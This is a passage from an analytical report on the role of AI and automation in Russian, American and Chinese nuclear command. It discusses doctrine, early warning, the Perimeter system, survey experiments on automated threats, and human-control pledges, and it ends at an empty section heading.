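Kristensen and colleagues write that probably only President Vladimir Putin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff hold the briefcases used to authorise a launch. Putin's order needs the signature of one of the other two. An attacker could therefore prevent a valid order by killing Putin or both of the others, unless Russia has secret arrangements for replacing them.

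### The 2024 doctrine

Russia's current doctrine, which Putin approved in 2024, lists five conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons. In simplified form:

1. Russia has reliable data that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at it or its allies.
2. An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad.
3. An enemy acts against important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.
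4. A conventional attack on Russia or Belarus critically threatens their sovereignty or territory.
5. Russia has reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border.

The first condition allows launch on warning, even if the incoming missiles are not nuclear. The third could cover a cyberattack on the command network. The fourth, on conventional attacks, is looser than in the 2020 version, which required such an attack to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans to match.

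These conditions permit a nuclear response but do not commit Russia to one. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 destroyed nuclear-capable bombers, which arguably met the third condition, but Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. The vague wording leaves Putin free to decide. A computer would need exact rules, such as a threshold for how many drones count as a large number.

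### Gaps in early warning

Two of the five conditions depend on "reliable data", which Russia may struggle to get. *Early warning*, a 2026 page on the researcher Pavel Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, says that four of Russia's new warning satellites may be operational. Four could watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

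Even the figure of four is uncertain. At the end of 2025, a lack of orbit corrections suggested that only one of the satellites still worked. Older Russian satellites had to hold precise orbits because they detected missiles against the background of space. The new ones apparently look down at the Earth and can tolerate more drift, so some that seemed to have failed may be working normally.

Russia also has warning radars at ten sites at home and one in Belarus, but radars detect an attack much later than satellites do. A warhead at an altitude of 1,100 km comes over a radar's horizon when it is about 3,500 km away. If an intercontinental missile covers 10,000 km in 30 minutes, it crosses the last 3,500 km in about ten. Satellites that detected the launch would give Russia nearly 30 minutes of warning. AI might extract more from the available satellite data, but it could not detect a launch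 in an area no satellite was observing.

A government with poor warning of an attack can fire on weak evidence, or it can make sure it can still fire after the enemy's warheads land. The Soviet Union may have preferred the second option. A 2019 post in Podvig's *Blog archive* is titled "Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture? The Soviet Union didn't".

### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, was meant to make retaliation possible even if a first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

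1. Someone activated the system. They do not specify who or when.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

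The official could then order the launch. On this account, Perimeter was at most semi-automatic, because the machine controlled who had the authority to launch and a person decided whether to use it. The arrangement resembled the advance authority that President Eisenhower gave some American commanders, except that the authority took effect only when the sensors and the dead link together indicated that the leaders had been killed.

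Accounts disagree about how much of this is still true. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system "may still be active in some form", while a 2026 post on Podvig's website is titled "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away". McDonnell and colleagues say that Perimeter reportedly allows some automated operations and that questions remain about how it functions. Russia maintains unarmed missiles at Yurya as a backup for transmitting launch codes in a war, but their existence does not show whether a person or a machine would start the transmission.

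Requiring several conditions at once makes an accidental launch less likely. Suppose that during a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion, the link has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the officer has a 1 in 2 chance of ordering a launch. If these events are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 200,000. But if whatever misleads the sensors also cuts the link half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 4,000. A heavy conventional attack on Moscow might shake the ground and cut cables, although it would not produce the radiation that Perimeter also checked for.

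Perimeter could have made a nuclear war by mistake less likely. A leader who trusted it would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since the Soviet Union could still retaliate if the warning proved true and the leader died. Perimeter also illustrates a problem with the idea of automation as a threat, because Moscow kept the system secret and so could hardly have used it to frighten the United States into concessions. The secrecy fits Schwartz and Horowitz's view that Perimeter was fundamentally defensive.

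### Poseidon and the other new weapons

Russia has also tried to secure its ability to retaliate by building weapons that can evade missile defences. Putin presented six of them in March 2018. The table is based on Cole's (2026) review, *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, with additions from other sources.

| Weapon | What it is | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy missile for silos, to replace the SS-18 | Successful test in May; may be entering service |
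| Avangard | Hypersonic glider that a large missile carries into flight | Combat readiness not independently confirmed |
| Kinzhal | Ballistic missile launched from aircraft | Used in Ukraine with conventional warheads |
| Zircon | Hypersonic missile launched from ships, submarines or land | Used in Ukraine with conventional warheads |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | Apparently successful long flight in October 2025; status unclear |
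| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Still in trials |

Several of these weapons have a poor record. Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* reports at least three failed Sarmat tests between successful ones in April 2022 and May 2026. After the May test, the commander of Russia's missile forces promised a first Sarmat regiment by the end of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026). Satellite images published in November show activity around a silo at the regiment's intended base. Burevestnik had only two partial successes in at least 13 tests before its flight in October 2025. Ukraine says it has shot down Kinzhals, which Russia had called impossible to intercept.

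Poseidon is the most relevant to automation because it would travel for days without a crew. Its reported range is 10,000 km and its reported maximum depth is 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon as standard, can reportedly hold six. It put to sea in August 2026, six years after it was supposed to enter service.

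Official statements about Poseidon's readiness are inconsistent. Putin announced in November 2025 that it was ready for deployment, Cole reports. In July 2026, according to the Russian state news site Vesti (2026), he said it was in its final stage and that work to put it on combat duty was continuing. Experts quoted by the Russian newspaper Izvestia, and relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), expect the first Poseidons to begin combat duty before 2030.

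The same report gives Poseidon a top speed of 110 to 130 km/h, at which it would take three to four days to travel 10,000 km. That is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, but Poseidon is suitable for retaliation because it could arrive long after the missiles and would pass beneath every missile defence. It adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate today, since most surviving missile warheads would get through anyway. It is better understood as a hedge against much stronger American defences.

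Poseidon would have to navigate by itself, but it could follow a programmed route without machine learning. One of the Izvestia experts says that it could also wait motionless in the ocean and start when it received a signal. If so, getting the signal to it underwater would be difficult, and recalling it afterwards might be harder. A Poseidon that started by itself after losing contact with Russia would not need the signal, but a broken antenna could then cause it to launch a nuclear attack. No public evidence shows that Russia has built one that works this way.

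Russia may also attack the satellites that would guide a strike on its forces. Stein (2026) writes in *Taking LEO Off the Board* that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war. Ordinary anti-satellite missiles would do little against a constellation of hundreds of satellites, but a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many at once. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. In November 2026, German intelligence reportedly warned that Russia could deploy one within two months, which the Kremlin denied.

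### What Russian officials want from AI

Russian leaders want AI in military decisions, but public statements do not call for giving it launch authority. In December 2022 Putin called for AI at every level of military decision-making. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes a 2021 text by experts at a Russian defence ministry research centre. They wanted AI to support decisions on using strategic nuclear forces by analysing the changing political and military situation, while "leaving the final decision-making power to the relevant officials".

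That would satisfy only the weakest of the three safeguards described earlier, a person's approval of the launch. The Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov, whom Zatsepina cites, finds a consensus in Russia that people should keep full control. He also finds a continuing debate about automating parts of early warning and nuclear command.

McDonnell and colleagues find that Russian military writers distinguish hype about AI from what current systems can do, and worry about design errors and about enemies attacking through the software. The writers insist on keeping humans in the loop, especially in nuclear operations. These writings are better evidence of professional opinion than of what Russia has installed, and Zatsepina makes no claims about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making.

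Zatsepina worries that AI might misread Russian behaviour, or that Russia's AI might misread the West. The Russian term for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means something closer to restraining or holding back. It covers active steps to shape an opponent's behaviour in peace and war, while Western writers usually use "deterrence" to mean the threat of a response. A program trained on Western assumptions might therefore classify a Russian show of force as preparation for an attack when Moscow meant it as a warning. Human analysts make this mistake too, and a program trained on Russian doctrine might make it less often. The error is plausible, but Zatsepina does not estimate how likely it is.

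Sources disagree about whether Russia has pledged to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Schwartz and Horowitz say that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made some public commitment to this, and that Russia has not. The count by Jensen and colleagues mentioned earlier includes Russia among the states with some commitment. The sources may differ on what qualifies as a commitment. Russian officials often say that military AI will remain under human control, which is broader but less specific than a promise about nuclear launch. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to promise never to leave a nuclear decision to AI. China made a joint statement with the United States that November, but Russia has made no equivalent statement.

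### Why a machine might make a threat believable

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out could be suicidal. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that massive conventional attacks could make a preventive nuclear strike possible. Russian officials have issued many such warnings during the war in Ukraine, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon.

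Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation could make such threats more believable. They use the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader could program a computer to launch if an opponent crosses a certain line, even if launching would then be irrational.

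A simple calculation shows when this might work. Suppose an opponent would gain B by crossing the line and suffer D if the threat were carried out, and believes that this will happen with probability r. The opponent should back down when

r × D > B

or when r is greater than B/D. If automation raised r from 40% to 52%, an opponent with a threshold of 45% would change its mind. One with a threshold of 20% would have backed down anyway, and one with a threshold of 70% would still cross the line. Automation could therefore make a threat considerably more credible while changing few decisions.

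### Testing the theory on citizens and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory in three survey experiments. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the United Kingdom and elsewhere if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin makes the final decision to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed Putin's order, and in the AI version the automated system is switched on.

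| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 members of Parliament |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Versions each person saw | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use with automation | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | About 39% either way |
| Willingness to back down with automation | Significantly greater | Greater, but not significantly | About 9 points greater |
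| Perceived risk of an accident with automation | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

In Study 1, automation raised the share of people who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%, but 42 to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. The automated threat did not significantly increase people's general sense of threat from Russia, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three to rise, which would have been a disadvantage for Russia. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

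Study 2 removed a sentence from Study 1's automated version saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might allow him to override it. Without that sentence, the effect on credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the same direction. One possible reason is that people thought Putin could still stop the launch. The estimate was also less precise, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other.

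The politicians were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people, but they did not think nuclear use was more likely. This conflicts with the theory's main mechanism, in which people back down because they find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates for a machine, which cannot be bargained with, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that a new kind of threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

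Schwartz and Horowitz showed each politician both versions because a sample of 117 was too small to split efficiently. Seeing both may have prompted some politicians to answer them differently. If so, it is odd that they gave almost identical estimates of the chance of nuclear use for both.

### Could Russia prove that the machine was on?

The experiments leave out the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing an opponent that the system is active, because participants knew from the scenario that it was. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges that a real state would struggle to prove this. The state would not share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it, and it could gain by bluffing. Public statements, intelligence from spies or a demonstration might help, but an opponent could still suspect that Putin had kept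 a way to switch the system off.

If opponents thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and their estimates moved in proportion, the 12.3-point increase from Study 1 would shrink to about 3 points. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat does not need to be certain to frighten people. The politicians' answers somewhat support this, since the politicians became more willing to back down without thinking nuclear use more likely. But nobody has tested how people react when they doubt that the system exists.

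Leaders also have strong reasons not to build such a system. Suppose that during a war with NATO, the warning sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistakenly triggering a launch. Over 60 days, the chance of an accidental nuclear attack would be about 6%. Perimeter offers little reassurance, because its sensors were built to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, which are much rarer and more distinctive than NATO aircraft flying near Estonia. Gaps in Russia's satellite coverage would make the risk harder to estimate.

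An automated threat would also conflict with Russia's usual approach to deterrence. Zatsepina notes that the 2024 doctrine stresses keeping opponents unsure about the scale, time and place of retaliation. To make an automated threat work, Putin would have to announce a precise line and then give up the power to ignore a violation. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders are unlikely to take that step, but that one losing a war might gamble on it. An autocrat who distrusted his generals might also seem more likely to hand launch authority to a computer, which would make his claim to have done so easier to believe.

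## The United States, and how the three states compare

The United States keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, promises to defend more than 30 allies with them, and aims many of them at its opponents' nuclear forces. These policies make AI-assisted counterforce more useful to Washington than to a state that plans only to retaliate. However, the publicly documented uses of AI in American nuclear forces are mostly maintenance, research and other support work. The United States publishes far more than China or Russia, so any comparison of the three relies on uneven evidence.

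### First use, allies and damage limitation

The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the last full public statement of American nuclear policy, said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The Biden administration considered but rejected a no-first-use pledge because rivals were building non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. A president might use nuclear weapons first without attempting a disarming first strike, for example by firing one or two small weapons at an invading army's bases to halt the invasion.

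Much of the case for keeping the option of using nuclear weapons first concerns allies, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the other members of NATO. An ally losing a conventional war might need the American nuclear threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. But the threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would lead to the destruction of American cities. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

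Damage limitation is a partial answer. In the earlier example of an enemy with 50 launchers, better tracking cut the average number that survived a strike from 15 to 2.5. Suppose each launcher carries one warhead, and a president would risk losing up to three cities to protect an ally. Few people would believe the American promise if 15 launchers were expected to survive. It would be easier to believe if the average were 2.5, although there would still be about a one-in-four chance that more than three survived, and any submarine that escaped would add to the damage.

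In 2013 the Obama administration told planners to keep "significant counterforce capabilities" and not to rely on threatening cities. One reason for such a policy is that the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. Weapons aimed at an enemy's forces are also useful in retaliation, against missiles the enemy has held back. Counterforce targeting therefore does not prove that a state plans to strike first.

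A state that plans only to retaliate against cities has much less use for software that finds launchers. Cities do not move, and by the time such a state fires, the enemy may have launched many of its missiles. Russia differs because, like the United States, it allows first use and can attack silos. But the American weapons it would most need to find are on submarines in the open ocean, which AI is least likely to expose. Chinese and Russian forces depend more on mobile launchers and on submarines in smaller seas, so better tracking would help the United States more.

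### How American sensors look to rivals

Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, has both defensive and offensive duties. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, its future commander said it deters strategic attacks on the United States and its allies and, when directed, "is ready to prevail in conflict" (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). Its responsibilities include nuclear command and "global strike".

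Chinese suspicion of such capabilities predates the current interest in AI. The EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* reports that an American nuclear review meant to be conciliatory led some Chinese experts to fear that Washington wanted to dominate China and Russia with fast, long-range conventional missiles and missile defence. If conventional missiles could destroy nuclear launchers, a president could attack them without being the first to use a nuclear weapon. AI-assisted tracking would make such missiles more useful, and Golden Dome would strengthen American missile defence.

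The United States would have reasons to build tracking satellites even if it had no interest in nuclear counterforce. In a war over Taiwan, it would want to find Chinese launchers before they fired conventional missiles at its ships and bases. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a search for conventional launchers would also find nuclear ones.

Suppose Chinese planners see a 20% chance that Washington wants to be able to disarm China. Suppose they also see a 95% chance that it would build the satellites if it wanted that ability, and an 80% chance if it wanted them only for conventional war. Seeing the satellites should raise their estimate from 20% to only about 23%. But the satellites could track nuclear launchers whatever their original purpose, and a later president might use them that way. Planners who must protect a force for decades therefore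 have good reason to respond to what the satellites can do.

### The promise to keep a human in the loop

In 2021 a commission created by Congress urged the government to affirm publicly that only people can authorise nuclear use, and to seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

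This promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends it to at least some of the warning data and advice that reach the president. But the review did not define which actions are critical or what the human must be able to check. An officer who passed on a program's warning without seeing the original sensor data might satisfy the wording while adding little protection.

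The Pentagon uses a looser standard for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "loop". Saalman reports that Horowitz, who helped draft the directive, says "loop" wrongly implies that a person supervises a weapon continuously until it hits its target. The two standards could conflict in systems used in both nuclear and conventional war, such as bombers and warning satellites.

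Congress has moved slowly towards a legal ban on autonomous nuclear launches. In 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to deny funds for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 was milder. According to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the act set a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. This statement of policy deals less with how AI may shape the decision itself.

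In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stronger rule in its draft of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the rule would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft would also create a record of failures and near misses involving military AI. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that military AI systems work against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

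The committee left out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. China and Russia might have cared more about that ban, since they have more to fear from an American computer that helps find their missiles than from one that launches by itself. But they could not easily have verified it, and it might not have covered sensors built for conventional war. The launch ban was not yet law in December, when Representative Mike Rogers introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

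### Policy under the Trump administration

The Trump administration did not publish a nuclear posture review in 2025, so it has not renewed the 2022 promise in a new review. According to Saalman's February 2026 survey, it had not explicitly withdrawn the promise either. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, repeated the promise almost word for word to the Senate in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. He also told senators that his command would use machine learning to speed up human decisions, and that he saw opportunities to bring it into "the nuclear systems architecture".

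The latest American and Chinese AI policies did not mention nuclear command, according to an October 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The commentary raised the question of whether the two governments had overlooked the subject or were being deliberately ambiguous, and described further steps beyond the Biden–Xi statement as unlikely in the short term. By November 2026 Trump and Xi had reached their own understanding on keeping humans involved in military AI decisions, though it was vaguer about nuclear weapons.

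Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded Cotton in December 2025, has presented AI as part of a much larger modernisation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI, autonomous weapons and quantum technology were changing the character of war. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, he said at his command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers and modernising nuclear command.

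Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, despite the priority these speeches seem to give it. They say work continues on some applications, such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. American forces have already used AI for intelligence and planning in operations against Iran. Tools that prove useful there could later spread to nuclear staffs, who also analyse intelligence and write plans.

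### What SIPRI documents

Saalman's survey for SIPRI includes official American documents, company announcements and press reports. The table groups its main examples by how closely they relate to nuclear operations.

| Area | What Saalman reports | Connection to nuclear operations |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead stockpile | AI for simulation, finding new materials, and analysing inspection and test data | Direct, but not part of launch decisions |
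| National laboratories | Access to OpenAI's models for up to 15,000 scientists; plans to run one on a Los Alamos supercomputer | Partly direct, including work on securing nuclear weapons and materials |
| B-52H bomber | Drones that inspect its surface, data analysis for mission planning, and planned pods with AI-driven sensors | A nuclear bomber that also flies conventional missions |
| Command terminals, radios and conferencing | Potential uses of AI | Direct, but use not confirmed |
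| F-35 fighter | Software that predicts maintenance needs | Indirect; one version can carry nuclear bombs |
| Experimental aircraft | AI pilots, including one that flew in formation with a nuclear-capable F-15E | Remote |
| Minuteman III and Trident II missiles | No explicit mention of AI | None documented |

The best-documented uses of AI in US nuclear forces are in maintenance, research and testing, which fits the common view that machine learning in nuclear forces mainly does support work. The evidence on command systems is much weaker, because a list of places where the Air Force could use AI does not show that it has done so. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for command and control and decision support, but these covered military work in general.

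Some of Saalman's links to nuclear weapons are also weak. She treats tests on the X-62, a modified F-16, as significant partly because engineers once used the aircraft to develop technology for the F-22, which she calls technically nuclear-capable. The F-22 has no nuclear mission. Such tests show that AI can fly a fighter, but they reveal little about how the United States would use AI in a nuclear war.

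American experts also worry that AI could threaten their own forces. Saalman cites a 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The study suggested exploring road-mobile missiles as a backup in case AI and better sensors exposed American submarines. Given the evidence on submarines, this looks like a precaution against an unlikely breakthrough. Road-mobile missiles would also have to hide from satellites, as Chinese and Russian launchers do now.

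### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated retaliation system in an article called *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, choose a response and give the order. The AI system they proposed would detect the attack, select a response decided in advance and direct the forces to carry it out. It would go further than Perimeter, which left the final decision to an officer. Lowther and McGiffin renewed the argument in 2024.

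The proposal addresses a real weakness. An enemy would have more reason to try to kill the president if it believed that doing so would prevent retaliation. Automation would raise the share of surviving weapons whose crews receive a valid order, which is c in the formula for arriving warheads.

Luke O'Brien, one of the critics, replied that the United States did not need to respond so fast because its submarines would survive. He also doubted that AI was reliable enough for the task. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

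The reply about submarines is strong but incomplete, because American crews need a code from outside to fire, so someone with authority has to survive and reach them. Successors based in several places, airborne command posts and backup radio links can address that problem while leaving the launch decision to people. These measures would not protect silo missiles in a very fast attack, but the United States does not depend on those missiles to retaliate.

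False alarms are a more serious objection. If a warning system gave a false alarm on one day in 100,000, as in the earlier example, and every alarm triggered a launch, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 30 years would be about 10%. If radars independently ruled out all but one false alarm in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 1 in 9,000. But if a shared flaw made the radars confirm half of the false alarms, the chance would be about 5%. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have to be extremely reliable in an attack that nobody could fully rehearse. The 2022 promise and the Senate committee's ban both rule out such a system.

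### How the three states compare

The table's entries on submarines and warning are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and its last row is an inference from each state's forces and public debates.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on hidden forces | Very high; quiet submarines with wide oceans to hide in | High; mobile launchers, and submarines in defended seas | High; mobile launchers, and a few noisier submarines |
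| Confidence in warning | Probably the highest | Limited by gaps in satellite coverage | Improving, but less tested |
| First use | Allowed, including to defend allies | Allowed under broad conditions | Ruled out by pledge, though launch on warning would strain it |
| Openness about nuclear command and AI | Greatest | Low | Low |
| Pledge on human control | Explicit for nuclear use in 2022 and 2024 | General statements about military AI; sources disagree on whether these count | Explicit for nuclear use in 2024; broader wording in 2025 |
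| Main danger from AI | False warnings and attacks on command | Loss of leaders or command links, and stronger missile defence | Exposed launchers and missed attacks |

The United States may have the least need for AI in early warning because its warning systems are already the best of the three. For this reason, Saalman (2020) expected AI in early warning to appeal more to China and Russia. That still fits China's interest in rapid response and Russia's trouble with satellites. However, China and Russia may also find it harder to check an AI system's warning, since they have fewer independent sensors to compare it with.

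Saalman also suggested that machines could avoid human error by basing decisions on objective criteria. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 gives reason to doubt this, because the software applied its rules consistently and was still wrong. Her account of how the rivals influence one another has held up better. She noted that Russia was more explicit than China about putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, and that the United States was no longer only prompting reactions from both countries but had begun to react to them too.

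In 2020 Saalman thought it might be too early for an official agreement on AI and nuclear risk, and recommended unofficial talks that could lead to three-way discussions. China and the United States agreed on their first official statement four years later, without Russia. Saalman also hoped the United States and Russia would extend New START. They did so in 2021, but the treaty has since expired.

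In their CNA study, McDonnell and colleagues described how the three states were using AI in nuclear operations, sketched the forces each might have around 2035, and held two workshops on how those forces could interact in a crisis. They concluded that AI could raise nuclear risk through technical failures, the way people use it, and leaders' uncertainty about the military balance. They concluded that it could also lower the risk by making weapons safer and forces more survivable, giving leaders more time, and helping to end crises.

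For several other uses, including missile defence, planning and the performance of conventional forces, McDonnell and colleagues thought the effect would depend on who used the AI and why. For example, the same tracking software could warn the United States of an attack or direct interceptors against Chinese retaliation. They also assumed that nuclear war would most likely grow out of a major conventional war. If so, American AI built for conventional war could affect nuclear risk more than any AI installed in nuclear command.

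Saltini's 2023 report covers the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She found that all five saw value in AI for understanding a situation, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. They also agreed on keeping humans in the loop, but it was unclear to what extent they meant the same thing by it. She recommended a moratorium on putting high-risk AI, such as large language models, into nuclear command.

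Existing research concentrated on the United States, so Saltini's project commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature to fill the gaps. A longer list of documented uses is better evidence of a state's openness than of how much AI it has adopted. Suppose each of the three rivals had 20 uses of AI in its nuclear forces, and outsiders could document ten of the American uses, four of the Chinese and two of the Russian. They might wrongly conclude that the United States was far ahead.

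The United States is also more open about some subjects than others. The government publishes its commanders' duties, its testimony to Congress and many maintenance contracts, but not how well its software tracks submarines or mobile launchers. China and Russia can therefore learn a good deal about who would order an American launch, but much less about whether the United States could find their weapons.

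## How beliefs about AI can weaken stability even if the forces survive

China and Russia must plan their nuclear forces without knowing how well American software can find them. If they overestimate it, they may adopt a policy of launching on warning or give more officers the power to fire, even though enough of their weapons would survive an attack. The software could create this danger even if it were far less capable than a disarming strike would require. The danger is plausible because a small doubt can justify a risky precaution, but the public record rarely shows which doubts influenced a government's decisions.

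### Being safe and feeling safe

Whether AI can find a hidden launcher depends on sensors, roads and countermeasures, but intelligence reports, worst-case planning and fear determine whether a government acts as if it can. China might feel exposed even if its forces are safe, because it overrates American satellites. The Soviet Union sometimes felt safe when its submarines were exposed, because it couldn't hear the American submarines trailing them.

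In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that mutual assured destruction holds when each side recognises that both can retaliate. Deterrence can therefore fail even when both sides are able to retaliate. A state that wrongly thinks it can destroy an enemy's nuclear force may attack it, and a state that wrongly thinks its own force is about to be destroyed may fire it early.

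### How a small doubt changes a state's choices

Suppose country A is building AI to track country B's missiles. The system does not work, but B cannot be sure of that. B expects a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which A would attack if it could disarm B, and a nuclear war would cost B 1,000 units. If b is the chance, in B's judgement, that the tracking works, B's expected yearly loss from simply waiting to retaliate after an attack is

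0.02 × b × 1,000 = 20b

B could instead let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Assume this would deter half of A's possible attacks but carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of accidental war. A larger arsenal would deter four-fifths of the attacks and cost 0.3 units a year. Launch on warning would deter all of them but carry a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of accidental war. The table shows B's expected yearly loss from each choice.

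| B's choice | b = 0 | b = 2% | b = 4% | b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and retaliate after an attack | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Delegate launch authority | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Build a larger arsenal | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Launch on warning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B does best to wait if it is sure the tracking fails, to delegate if it sees a 2% chance that the tracking works, to build at 4% and to launch on warning at 10%. Other numbers could change this order, and if crises were ten times rarer, B would need ten times as much doubt to justify each switch. But the tracking does not work, so if B launches on warning, it accepts about a 1.5% chance of accidental war over 30 years for protection it does not need. A is also worse off, because B's mistaken launch would hit A.

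Doubt can also make a crisis more dangerous. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave the name "critical risk" to the chance of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. If peace costs nothing, it equals

damage after striking first / damage after being struck first

In the earlier crisis example this was 20%, or 90% when the enemy's weapons were well hidden.

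B's weapons are well hidden, so A should attack only if it is more than 90% sure that B is about to. But B may suspect that A trusts its software to track B's weapons. B would then expect A to strike during a much milder scare, with a critical risk of only 20%. B can reach this conclusion even if it is certain that the tracking fails, because A's decision depends on what A believes. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether two rational players' fear of each other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of attack.

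Ellsberg showed that a weapon meant to strengthen deterrence could lower the critical risk on both sides. His example was a plan to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, because a Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. The missiles would therefore give Washington more to gain from striking first and Moscow more to fear from waiting. Software that tracks launchers is similar because it is most useful before the enemy has fired.

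### The RAND workshops of 2017

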